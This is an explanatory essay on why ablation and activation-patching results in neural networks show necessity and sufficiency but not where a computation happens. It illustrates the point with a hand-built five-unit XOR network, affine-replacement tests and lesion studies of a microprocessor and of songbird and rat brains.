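# Why a large lesion effect does not show where a neural network computes

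## What lesions, patching and restoration each measure

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs come out right, but there is no record of what each part of the network does. An obvious way to find out is to disable one part, run the network again, and record what it can no longer do. Researchers often use this method, which is called ablation or lesioning and is familiar from neurology.

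In a typical experiment, a language model answers 90% of a set of arithmetic questions correctly, a researcher disables one layer, and accuracy falls to 20%. The researcher concludes that this layer does the arithmetic. This conclusion combines three claims. The first is that the model needs the layer for these questions, and the experiment bears on that. The second is that the layer's contribution is enough to produce the answer. The third, which readers usually take away, is that the arithmetic happens in the layer, and a fall in accuracy is weak evidence for that.

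### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. This vector starts as an embedding, a learned code for the token, and every layer adds to it.

A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, forms a weighted mixture of their vectors, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the vector at its own position. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately and adds its result as well. Leaving out a rescaling step, and writing h for the vectors that enter the layer:

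h′ = h + attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts. After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by a fixed matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Experimenters often track the difference between two logits, such as those for "Rome" and "Paris", because it can reveal shifts too small to change the answer.

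Each component of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so the vector that leaves layer 20 is the sum of the embedding and everything layers 1 to 20 wrote at that position. Transformers are convenient to analyze in parts because of this, but a researcher can easily attribute to layer 20 something that layer 12 computed.

### Overwriting an activation

An activation is any of these intermediate values. A site is where an experimenter intervenes, which can be a layer, a head, a token position, a direction in the vector space, or a route between positions. In an ablation, the network runs normally up to the site, the experimenter overwrites the activation there, and later computation uses the new value.

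Ablating a component means replacing its output, and *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for that output and that nothing in the architecture favours any of the three common substitutes. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a sample of inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on some other input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the mean slightly more principled than zero, since an activation of zero has no special meaning. "Disabling a layer" is also ambiguous. It can mean zeroing what the layer adds to the residual stream, which skips the layer, or zeroing the residual stream after the layer, which also erases everything that came before.

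Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write all such replacements in the notation of causal inference. If f(x) is the output on input x, then f(x | do(h = v)) is the output on the same input when the experimenter sets activation h to the value v. With M as the measure of performance, the lesion effect is

M(f(x)) − M(f(x | do(h = v))),

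averaged over the test inputs. Barez and colleagues also define a necessity score, the share of the original performance that the ablation removes. For the arithmetic example it comes to 1 − 20/90, or about 0.78. If the questions offer five options each, though, 20% is what guessing would earn, and the ablation has destroyed everything there was to destroy while the score stops short of 1.

The choice of v hardly affected the necessity measurement in *Through the Looking Glass*. Removing the same components with each of the three substitutes changed the same predictions to within seven points. The paper attributes this to the fact that a large contribution disappears whichever value replaces it, which is reassuring for components with large contributions. But the choice of v can matter. Suppose a layer adds the same vector on every arithmetic prompt, and later layers depend on this fixed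 offset. Zero ablation removes the offset, and accuracy collapses. Mean ablation over arithmetic prompts replaces the offset with an identical vector, so accuracy does not change.

### Patching in both directions

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from a chosen second run. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt (the donor) and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt (the recipient) with one MLP output replaced by the saved one, and checks whether the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" change. Both prompts are English statements about a landmark's location, so the patch changes little besides the landmark. Ablating the same MLP output could hurt performance by removing information about the landmark, the language or the kind of statement. With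 "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the donor, the same procedure would test where the model represents the prompt's language.

Call the Colosseum prompt clean and the Louvre prompt corrupted. The experimenter can now patch either way:

- Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run, f(clean | do(h = h(corrupted))), and tests whether the behaviour breaks.
- Restoration, or denoising, puts a clean activation into the corrupted run, f(corrupted | do(h = h(clean))), and tests whether the behaviour comes back.

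A common score for the result is the fraction of the logit difference (LD) that the patch recovers, here as *Test, then Route* (2026) gives it:

R = (LD patched − LD recipient) / (LD donor − LD recipient)

If the difference between "Rome" and "Paris" is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted one, and restoring a site brings it to +2, then R is 6/8, or 0.75. The same paper also counts how often the answer flips, but only when the two candidate answers together keep at least 0.30 of the probability. Without this threshold, a patch that only disrupted the output could be counted as one that changed the answer.

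Noising and restoration can identify different components. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a component C that depends on two others, A and B. If C needs both, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring either one alone does not recover it because the other is still corrupted. If C needs only one of them, restoring either one recovers the behaviour, and noising either one alone does no damage. A researcher who uses only noising or only restoration will miss A and B in one of these cases.

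*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for a single-block network. Let α be a component's contribution on the recipient prompt, and δ the difference between α and its contribution on the donor prompt. The patching result depends on βδ and the ablation result on βα, where β is the same factor in both. Neither quantity bounds the other without further assumptions. Several redundant components can each flip the answer when patched, even though the network does not need any one of them.

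### Necessary, sufficient, and where it happens

A site is necessary for a behaviour if removing the site's contribution makes the behaviour fail. It is sufficient if supplying its contribution produces the behaviour, given the state of the rest of the network during the test. The locus of a quantity is the site where the network first forms that quantity from inputs that did not already carry it. Each of these descriptions holds only for a particular task, input distribution and, where the evidence comes from an intervention, replacement value. Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching supports no claims about behaviour outside the prompts used.

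The phrase "the rest of the network" matters in the definition of sufficiency because restoring one site in the Louvre run leaves the other sites to supply the grammar, the type of question and the fact that the answer should be a place. The test therefore doesn't detect components that handle what the two prompts share. A stricter test keeps a chosen set of components and knocks out the others. *Through the Looking Glass* does this at a single token position, where it zeroes every other MLP unit and attention channel and lets the chosen ones recompute from what remains. Barez and colleagues use a similar test for a circuit, which is a subset of components and connections that researchers credit with a task. They give everything outside the circuit its activations from a corrupted run. A site can easily pass the restoration test and fail the stricter one.

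Locus is the hardest of the three to establish, and a site can pass the tests for necessity and sufficiency without being the locus. One example is the residual stream at the final position after the last layer. Overwriting it with the vector from another prompt removes the original answer, and copying the clean vector into a corrupted run restores the answer in full, since the next-token logits depend on nothing else. The site is therefore necessary and sufficient for every next-token prediction, but the model does no arithmetic and recalls no geography there. To find a locus, an experimenter has to compare what enters a site with what leaves it.

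Restoring a component's clean value also restores the effects of earlier components, which is easy to overlook. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the mixture of the two words into the logit for "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the word embeddings, while restoration identifies only the neuron. The neuron's clean value already includes the head's contribution, because it comes from a run in which everything before the neuron was also clean. The neuron does combine the two words in this circuit, but if a later component only copied the neuron's output to the logits, restoring that component would work just as well.

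Recent papers still describe patching as a way of finding where computation happens. *Test, then Route* says that it localises computation by copying the residual stream at the last token position, one layer at a time. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as forming a plural when added to the residual stream. It reports perfect recovery at specific layers for four easy tasks on four or five of six models, and presents patching as evidence of where transfer between prompt templates is "computationally localized". Success at a given layer shows only that the residual stream at that point carries what the answer needs, in a form that later layers can use. The first layer at which the patch succeeds is where this information arrives, but the information may have been formed at another token position some layers earlier and then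 moved by attention.

The phrase "did not already carry it" is hard to apply. A layer is a fixed function of its inputs, so taken over all positions it cannot add information about the prompt. A powerful enough decoder could already extract the sum of 47 and 38 from the embeddings of the two numbers. But a layer can change the form of that information, for example by turning two separate numbers into a sum that the next layer can use directly. Any claim about where a quantity is computed therefore depends on which forms the researcher counts as carrying it.

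There may also be no single site, because several layers may each contribute part of a result. Comparing any one layer's input with its output would then show only a little of the progress. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) makes this claim about the recall of facts. Consistent with this, Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

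### The case for ablation

The best argument for ablation is that it tests causation, while attention maps and probes only show correlations. An attention map shows which tokens a head weights most heavily, but the model's predictions may not depend on those weights. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount experiments in which researchers altered attention patterns drastically and the predictions stayed the same. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a quantity from activations, and it can succeed even if the network never uses that quantity. Ablation changes one part of the network and keeps everything else, including the prompt, the same. Kadem and Zheng argue that if performance falls when a head is removed, the head must have been contributing causally. They conclude that ablation gives faithful explanations,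 meaning that removing the parts an explanation marks as important hurts performance and removing the rest does not.

The comparison with attention maps and probes is fair, and the drop is a causal effect. But ablation both removes the old value and introduces a new one, and the drop is the effect of both together. The standard of faithfulness does not help to separate them. Under that standard, an explanation is good if it predicts the results of ablations, so ablation meets it more or less by construction, and so would a layer that only forwards an answer from elsewhere. Kadem and Zheng concede much of this in their list of limitations, which includes activations that never occur in normal operation, backup heads that become active only when another head is missing, and the fact that ablation mainly tests necessity.

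*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, February 2026) sorts evidence by Judea Pearl's ladder, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals about a particular case. Its example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests. A probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations is evidence that refusal can be decoded there, but not that the layer computes it. An intervention that changes the refusal rate is evidence that intervening at that site changes refusal under the tested conditions, but it does not establish that the site is *the* refusal mechanism.

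Patching is one of the main cases in which Joshi and colleagues argue that papers claim more than their experiments show. A patching experiment measures the difference between a model's average output with a site patched and its average output without the patch. They say papers usually call the site "the mechanism", which implies that the behaviour needs that site and that no other site would do. Patching establishes neither claim. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supports. They had to infer the strength of each claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, and they present the result as a potential gap between wording and evidence. The study does not show how many of the underlying results are wrong.

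One proposed remedy is for researchers to state the estimand (the exact quantity the experiment estimates), the class of interventions, and the equivalence class (the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well), and to run both noising and restoration. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls for more evidence: patching that restores the behaviour, ablation that destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit that preserves it, and the same effect on held-out examples.

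Joshi and colleagues seem stricter about necessity than they need to be. They treat it as a counterfactual claim that ordinary interventions cannot test, because it concerns what would have happened on a particular input. But we can rerun a neural network on that same input with the site set to zero. The difficulty is deciding what to write at the site and what to hold fixed elsewhere, and they are right to demand that these choices be stated explicitly. However, their remedy does not settle where the network computes, since the final residual vector passes both the noising and restoration tests.

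In the arithmetic example, the lesion shows only that replacing this layer's output with its mean lowers accuracy on these questions by 70 points. Several explanations fit that same drop. The layer may do the arithmetic, or it may relay a result formed elsewhere. A relay can produce as large a drop as the site that does the arithmetic if it is a bottleneck, a site through which every path from the input to the answer runs. Redundancy can also hide a site that does compute, because other parts of the network make up for its loss. A third explanation is that the replacement value is off-distribution, and the later layers fail because it puts them into a state that ordinary inputs never produce. The new value may introduce false information as well as remove the correct information, and a patch can activate a pathway that is inactive in normal use.

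## A five-unit network in which every lesion has the same effect

A network small enough to work through by hand can show several of these explanations side by side. The network below was constructed rather than trained, solely to give five units with different jobs the same lesion effect.

It has two inputs, x1 and x2. Each is 0 or 1, and all four pairs are equally likely. The correct output is the exclusive or of the inputs, written x1 XOR x2, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The five units are:

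- A = x1
- B = x2
- C = |A − B|
- R = C
- K = 1, whatever the inputs

The output is 1 if R is greater than 1 − K/2, and 0 otherwise. Since K is always 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the network gets all four input pairs right. A and B each hold one of the XOR's two operands. C computes the XOR, so it is the locus. R is a relay that copies C's value, and K only sets the threshold.

### Five lesions

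Zeroing A turns C into |0 − B|, which equals x2, so the output is also x2. This is right for (0,0) and (0,1) and wrong for the other two pairs. Zeroing B makes the output x1, which is also right for two of the four pairs. Zeroing C or R makes the output 0 for every input, which is right for the two pairs whose XOR is 0. Zeroing K raises the threshold to 1, which R never exceeds, so the output is again always 0. All five lesions reduce accuracy from 100% to 50%, which is chance level.

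Mean ablation changes the result for only one unit, K. A, B, C and R each average 0.5. With A set to 0.5, C is 0.5 whether B is 0 or 1. That does not exceed the threshold, so the output is always 0. Ablating B, C or R also makes the output always 0, so accuracy stays at 50% for all four. K's mean is 1, its normal value, so accuracy returns to 100%. K is a simple example of a fixed offset that later parts of a network rely on. Trained networks can show similar conflicts between methods. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), zero ablation and resampling disagreed completely about the same neurons. In the five-unit network, the disagreement singles out K but leaves A, B, C and R tied.

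### Patching finds the operands

If the recipient run has input (0,0) and the donor run has input (1,0), the recipient's output is 0 and the donor's is 1. Copying A from the donor into the recipient makes C equal to |1 − 0|, so the recipient's output becomes 1. Copying C or R instead also makes the output 1. Copying B changes nothing, because B is 0 in both runs.

With this choice of donor, a researcher might wrongly conclude that A, C and R all carry the answer and that B has no part in the task. Experimenters usually pick two prompts with different answers because they want to see the answer change. But two input pairs with different XORs always differ in exactly one operand, so patching between them can show an effect at A or at B, but never at both.

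A donor with the same answer as the recipient is more informative here. With (0,0) as the recipient and (1,1) as the donor, both runs output 0. Copying C or R gives 0, as expected. Copying A alone changes the output to 1, the XOR of the donor's x1 and the recipient's x2, so A must carry an operand that a later unit combines with B. Copying B alone gives 1 for the same reason.

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) applies this logic to small trained networks whose architecture fixes where the computation can happen. In each network, a source sends a packet to a receiver, and answering a question requires first identifying an intermediate person. In the relay design, the receiver's decoder sees only the packet, so the source has to work out the answer and send it. In the recombination design, the source sends information about the person, and the receiver looks that person up in a private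 map. The experimenters transplanted packets between runs in 1,024 test cases for each of four networks. The relay networks always gave the donor's answer, while the recombination networks always gave an answer that mixed donor and recipient. Mixed answers can also reveal which input a route carries inside a trained transformer.

These results distinguish operands from answers, but not C from R. The two units hold the same value on every input, so for any donor, copying either one has the same effect. An experimenter who knew that C comes earlier could reasonably guess that C computes the answer, but could not be sure, because C might itself be a copy of a unit the experimenter had not patched.

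### Why a bottleneck passes both tests

C and R are both bottlenecks, and any bottleneck would behave this way. Suppose that every path from the input to the output passes through a site with activation s. The output is then some function g(s). If an experimenter overwrites s with a fixed value v, the output is g(v) for every input. If the new value comes from a randomly chosen, unrelated input, the output varies but is independent of the actual input. If the new value comes from a donor run, the output is the same as the donor's.

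So a bottleneck is always necessary and sufficient, however s was computed. The computation may have happened at the bottleneck or anywhere before it. A later site that only decodes s could also do some of it, since g can be any function.

A is not a bottleneck, although lesioning it has the same effect as lesioning any other unit. When A is set to zero, the output still follows x2, and accuracy is 50% only because x2 alone gives no information about the XOR. But patching A and B together always transfers the donor's answer. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the components that restore a behaviour as a cross-section of the circuit. In this network, the behaviour can be restored at three cross-sections, which are A with B, C alone, and R alone.

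The final residual vector at a transformer's last position passes both tests for this reason. The residual stream at any boundary between layers, taken across all token positions, is also a bottleneck. A 32-layer model has 31 such boundaries. The stream at each one is necessary and sufficient for every output the model gives, but an answer cannot first form at all of them.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, sees no prior reason to expect bottlenecks among single neurons, attention heads or learned features, though the whole residual vector can count as one. The output of one layer is usually not a bottleneck, because the residual stream carries earlier results past it. But information can only move between token positions through attention, so blocking attention to a token in every layer prevents that token from influencing the answer, even if the heads involved only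 copy information.

### Replacing a unit with an affine map

Patching replaces a unit's value but not the rule that produces it. C and R differ in that rule, so we distinguish them by changing it. We replace a unit with the best affine function of its immediate inputs (a weighted sum of those inputs plus a constant) and measure accuracy again.

R has one input, C, and the affine function 1·C + 0 reproduces it exactly. Accuracy stays at 100%. For C the replacement has the form w0 + w1·A + w2·B, and to get every pair right it must satisfy four conditions:

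- (0,0): w0 ≤ 0.5
- (1,0): w0 + w1 > 0.5
- (0,1): w0 + w2 > 0.5
- (1,1): w0 + w1 + w2 ≤ 0.5

Adding the conditions for (1,0) and (0,1) gives 2w0 + w1 + w2 > 1. Adding the conditions for (0,0) and (1,1) gives 2w0 + w1 + w2 ≤ 1. No weights can satisfy both inequalities, so XOR is not linearly separable. An affine function can still get three of the four pairs right. For example, A + B is wrong only for (1,1), so the best affine replacement reaches 75%.

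The patching columns below give the output when (0,0) is the recipient, and the other columns give accuracy.

| Unit | Zeroed | Set to its mean | Patched from (1,0) | Patched from (1,1) | Best affine replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| R | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| K | 50% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100% |

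Only the last column distinguishes C from the other units. But the replacement has to be a function of the unit's immediate inputs. If C merely copied a hidden unit that computed |A − B|, replacing C with an affine function of A and B would still fail, and the test would wrongly attribute the hidden unit's computation to C.

Researchers have run similar tests on real models, mostly to find out how much of the nonlinearity matters. *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (2021) trained linear approximators for the components of a language model and scored them by the angle between real and approximated outputs. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) computed the exact least-squares affine fit for every MLP in three small models. In GPT-2, the share of the variance in an MLP's output that the fit explained on unseen text (R²) ranged from 0.996 for the third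 MLP to 0.22 for the ninth.

Least squares is a stricter criterion than accuracy in the five-unit network. Neither A nor B correlates with the XOR, so the least-squares fit for C is the constant 0.5. This fit has an R² of 0 and gives the network an accuracy of 50%. The fit for R would have an R² of 1.

Whipp also put the fitted maps back into the models and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Replacing the second MLP raised perplexity by 1.1 points in GPT-2 and by 63 points in Pythia-160m, even though the two models have the same width, depth and activation function. How much an MLP does beyond an affine map evidently depends on training. Whipp then tested whether products of inputs explain what the affine maps missed. For inputs of 0 and 1, XOR is A + B − 2AB, so adding a single product term to an affine map would capture C completely. In the real models,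 adding 16 product terms typically raised R² by less than 0.01. This is evidence against the MLPs relying on a few simple XOR-like operations, though a test with only 16 terms could miss hundreds of separate ones.

In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026), replacing any one MLP from layer 2 to layer 15 of GPT-2 Medium raised perplexity by only 1.6 to 2.5%. Replacing the last layer's MLP raised it by 12.3%, and replacing the first layer's MLP in Pythia-2.8B raised it by 513%. An MLP would match R's pattern if lesioning it had a large effect but replacing it had a small one.

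But averages over ordinary text can hide a computation. Balogh found that most MLP operations are close to linear and that a small share account for most of the performance lost when they are replaced with linear maps. The same token can need the nonlinear part in one context and not in another. A layer could therefore pass the test on Wikipedia articles and still do arithmetic on the rare prompts that require it, so the test has to use inputs on which the behaviour occurs. Poor fitting causes the opposite error, making a layer seem to compute much more than it does. Whipp trained an affine map for GPT-2's second MLP by gradient descent, and after 3,000 steps its R² was only about 0.25, while the exact solution scores 0.95.

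The test also rests on the assumption that the computation of interest is not itself an affine map. Suppose the target is x1 + x2 instead of x1 XOR x2, and C = A + B. C now forms the sum, which neither of its inputs carried, yet an affine function replaces it perfectly, so C would count as a relay under the test. The same problem can arise in arithmetic, where a layer could add two numbers by adding two vectors. Conversely, an affine function can fail to replace a unit that only cleans up a noisy signal by pushing values towards 0 or 1, even though the unit forms nothing new. The test can show that a site forms something its inputs did not already carry in affine form, but not whether that is the quantity of interest.

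### Adding a second copy

Redundancy causes a different problem. Let C1 and C2 both equal |A − B|, and let R = max(C1, C2). Zeroing either C1 or C2 alone leaves R unchanged, so accuracy stays at 100%, while zeroing both lowers it to 50%. Zeroing R still lowers accuracy by 50 points. Ranking the units by lesion effect would therefore put R at the top and the two units that compute the XOR at the bottom.

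Splitting a computation between neurons can distort the ranking even without a spare copy. An ordinary network might compute the original C by summing the outputs of two neurons, max(A − B, 0) and max(B − A, 0). Each detects one of the two pairs whose XOR is 1, so zeroing either neuron leaves accuracy at 75%. Zeroing R, which only copies their sum, has twice the effect of zeroing either neuron.

With two copies, the result of patching depends on which run is the donor. If the recipient is (0,0) and the donor is (1,0), copying C1 or C2 alone changes the answer to 1. If the recipient is (1,0) and the donor is (0,0), copying either one alone leaves the answer unchanged, because the other is still 1. This makes C1 and C2 an example of the redundant components in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*.

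C1 and C2 feed an OR gate, and automated methods for finding circuits have trouble with OR gates. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) built one in a one-layer transformer with two attention heads, using the formula 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where x and y are the heads' outputs and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The formula gives 1 if either head outputs 1. On a prompt where both heads output 1, none of the three methods in the paper identified both heads.

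Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort connections into AND gates, OR gates and what they call ADDER gates, where contributions add up. Because noising and restoration miss different gates, they argue that connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by restoration belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. In the language models they examined, OR gates typically joined backup paths for one function, and AND gates joined paths for different functions that the task needs together.

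They also claim that any circuit is a combination of the three gates, but XOR is a counterexample. With (0,0) as the clean input and (1,1) as the corrupted one, corrupting either operand alone changes the output and corrupting both changes it back, which none of the three gates does.

Philosophers of causation call the problem of the two copies overdetermination. On the counterfactual theory that Mueller traces to David Lewis, one event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without it. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it, then by this test neither rock broke it, because the bottle would have broken without that rock. Mueller argues that such cases are rare in everyday life but common in neural networks, where thousands of neurons act at once. Two neurons may each push a third close to its maximum activation,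 so that removing one hardly lowers it. He advises ablating components when they are active and also injecting high activations when they are not.

Preemption is a related problem, in which a second cause would have acted if the first had not prevented it. Self-repair in language models has this structure, with backup heads that compensate after an ablation. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes Joseph Halpern's remedy, which is to hold some other variables fixed while testing a cause. An experimenter can hold a backup head at its value from the intact run and then ablate the main head, so that the backup cannot compensate and the loss becomes visible. This does not help with C1 and C2, since C2's normal value is already enough to produce the answer. The experimenter has to remove both, and in a large network the number of combinations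 to try soon becomes unmanageable.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves a version of the problem for two units that both copy a single input into an OR gate. A circuit containing either copy alone reproduces the behaviour as well as a circuit containing both, and preferring smaller circuits doesn't determine which copy to keep. Setting one copy to 1 while the input is 0 rules out the circuit that contains only the other copy, because the real network then outputs 1 and that circuit predicts 0. The paper adds that finding interventions that distinguish the candidate circuits is an open problem in larger networks.

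The same paper argues that a component's measured effect is well defined but does not establish the *locus* of a mechanism, and it attributes this to overdetermination. The conclusion is right, but the explanation is too narrow, because the original five-unit network has no redundancy and lesions and patches still cannot distinguish C from R.

Redundancy can also make the affine test give the wrong result. If the experimenter replaces only C1 with a constant 0.5, C2 keeps accuracy at 100%, so both copies have to be replaced. If the experimenter then picks the weights that give the best accuracy, A − B can replace C1 and B − A can replace C2. R takes the larger of the two, which is |A − B|, and accuracy is 100%. This wrongly suggests that neither copy computes XOR, because R now computes the XOR that it only passes on in the intact network. Fitting each replacement to the output of the unit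 it replaces avoids this error. Least squares gives 0.5 for both copies, and accuracy drops to 50%.

A component can also affect a second component that affects the output, yet have no effect on the output itself. Mueller takes an example from the philosopher Ned Hall: a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and he survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but without the boulder he would have survived anyway. A search that keeps only components with an effect on the output will miss such a component.

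*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* deals with this by changing what the experiment measures. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M contained an attention feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, with nothing feeding into it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of on the model's answer. This search found a chain of earlier features that detect first particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. In the network with two copies, measuring C1's activation instead of the output would show that C1 depends on A and B, even though zeroing C1 never changes the output.

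## Lesions in a microprocessor and in mouse visual cortex

Engineers know what every part of a microprocessor does, so it is a good system for checking what lesions reveal. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. They used a simulation, based on microscope photographs of the chip, that models 3,510 transistors (electronic switches) accurately enough to run the original games. They treated three of these games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

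They disabled one transistor at a time, started each game, and checked whether the chip got as far as drawing the first frame. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference to any game, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly off.)

### Why there is no Donkey Kong transistor

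Jonas and Kording reject the conclusion that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong because its loss stops only that game. A game is a list of instructions in memory, such as an instruction to add two numbers, and the transistors form circuits that execute these instructions for whatever program is running. An adder, for example, sometimes has to carry a 1 from one binary digit to the next. If a lesion corrupts one particular carry, only games that need this carry before their first frame will fail the test. If Donkey Kong is the only such game, the transistor looks specific to it, although it does the same job in every program. If the test ran past the first frame, the same lesion might stop all three games.

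Jonas and Kording lesioned each transistor by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on rather than removing it. A NAND gate, one of the chip's basic circuits, outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1, and it has a switching transistor for each input. If one transistor is stuck on, the gate still inverts the other input, but if it is stuck off, the gate always outputs 1. If a game keeps that transistor's input at 1 throughout start-up, sticking the transistor on changes nothing, but sticking it off could stop the game. Some of the 1,565 apparently dispensable transistors may therefore be necessary, just as K is necessary in the five-unit network even though mean ablation leaves accuracy at 100%.

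The chip is a hard case for lesion studies because a general-purpose processor runs every program on the same circuits. Jonas and Kording concede that a large mammalian brain is far more specialized. But an experimenter can make the same mistake with any system whose parts do not correspond to the tasks being tested. In a language model, for example, removing a circuit that researchers credit with one task can harm others.

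Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the experimenter controlled what code the processor was running, for instance by making it repeat a single arithmetic operation. A transistor whose loss stops addition and nothing else would be a good candidate for part of the adder, though it might only carry numbers to the adder. They also discuss a stricter standard, describing a part's inputs, outputs and the transformation between them so accurately that an artificial component could replace it. The affine replacements in the five-unit network were a small version of this test.

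### A songbird that sings without Nif

Brains, unlike microprocessors, adjust to damage, which can make a temporary loss more harmful than a permanent one. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) found an example in zebra finches, which learn a courtship song and repeat it with little variation. Researchers believe that a brain area called HVC generates the song's timing. HVC receives excitatory input from another area, Nif, but earlier lesion studies had found that birds without Nif still sing their songs.

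Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had broken down into variable, unstructured sounds like those of a young bird starting to learn, or of an adult without HVC. The same dose injected just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the disruption was probably not caused by the drug leaking into HVC. The researchers also destroyed Nif in five birds. When these birds first sang again, two days later, their songs were much as they had been before, and they had had no chance to relearn them through practice.

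To find out what happened during those two days, the researchers used an electric current to destroy Nif on one side while recording from HVC. This destroyed more than 80% of it in four of 11 birds. In these four, HVC's activity dropped immediately. The birds began singing again after 1.3 hours on average, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. Their songs were back to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity during singing had recovered by the third.

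Otchy and colleagues favour an explanation based on homeostasis, in which neurons adjust their own excitability until their activity returns to its usual level. They built a computer model of HVC as a chain of neurons, each setting off the next. Without input from Nif, many neurons in the model don't reach their firing threshold, so the sequence slows or stops early. Lowering their thresholds lets the sequence run to the end again. The real birds also sang more slowly and broke off more songs after the lesion, and both effects faded over the following days. This fits the model, though other mechanisms could produce the same recovery.

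Otchy and colleagues found a similar result in rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Injecting muscimol into motor cortex severely disrupted this skill in five rats, but rats with permanent motor cortex lesions performed it normally when tested 5 to 10 days after the lesion. One rat went through both procedures and showed both results.

Otchy and colleagues describe these findings using a distinction from genetics. A brain area is permissive for a behaviour if the behaviour requires the area's activity but the area supplies no essential information for the underlying computations or memories. It is instructive if it contributes "essential information or computation" that the circuits producing the behaviour could not get elsewhere. An area's role depends on the behaviour. Nif seems to be permissive for singing a learned song, but young birds need its input to HVC to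 learn a song by imitation.

In the five-unit network, K is permissive because it only sets the threshold. A, B, C and R are all instructive, even though R only copies C.

### Whether an area is necessary if the animal recovers

The songbird study challenged a very common kind of experiment. In The Scientist's *Complications of Brain Manipulations*, neuroscientist Giulio Tononi said that people could have suspected such effects at a distance, but nobody had shown them so explicitly. Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics (the control of neurons with light), was less surprised. He told Reardon (2015), in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, that the brain operates on several time scales, so any one manipulation may show only part of how it works.

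However, recovery from a lesion does not prove that the lost area was permissive. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, point out that other circuits could take over from an area that was originally instructive. An animal might also relearn the task or solve it with different cues. Otchy and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing skills that the animals could not practise between the lesion and the test. Preventing practice is difficult in studies of vision or hearing, because animals use these senses all the time.

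Seghier and Price (2023), in *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, recount Karl Lashley's observation decades ago that animals often regain a lost behaviour after a change in input or context, or even after a second lesion. If a second lesion restores a behaviour, the tissue destroyed first was not necessary for it. Grobstein reviewed such cases and concluded that lesions can prove that a circuit is adequate for a behaviour, but not that it is necessary. The surviving circuits must be adequate for any behaviour the animal keeps, but an animal may lose a behaviour because the lesion disturbed a distant area that would otherwise have supported it.

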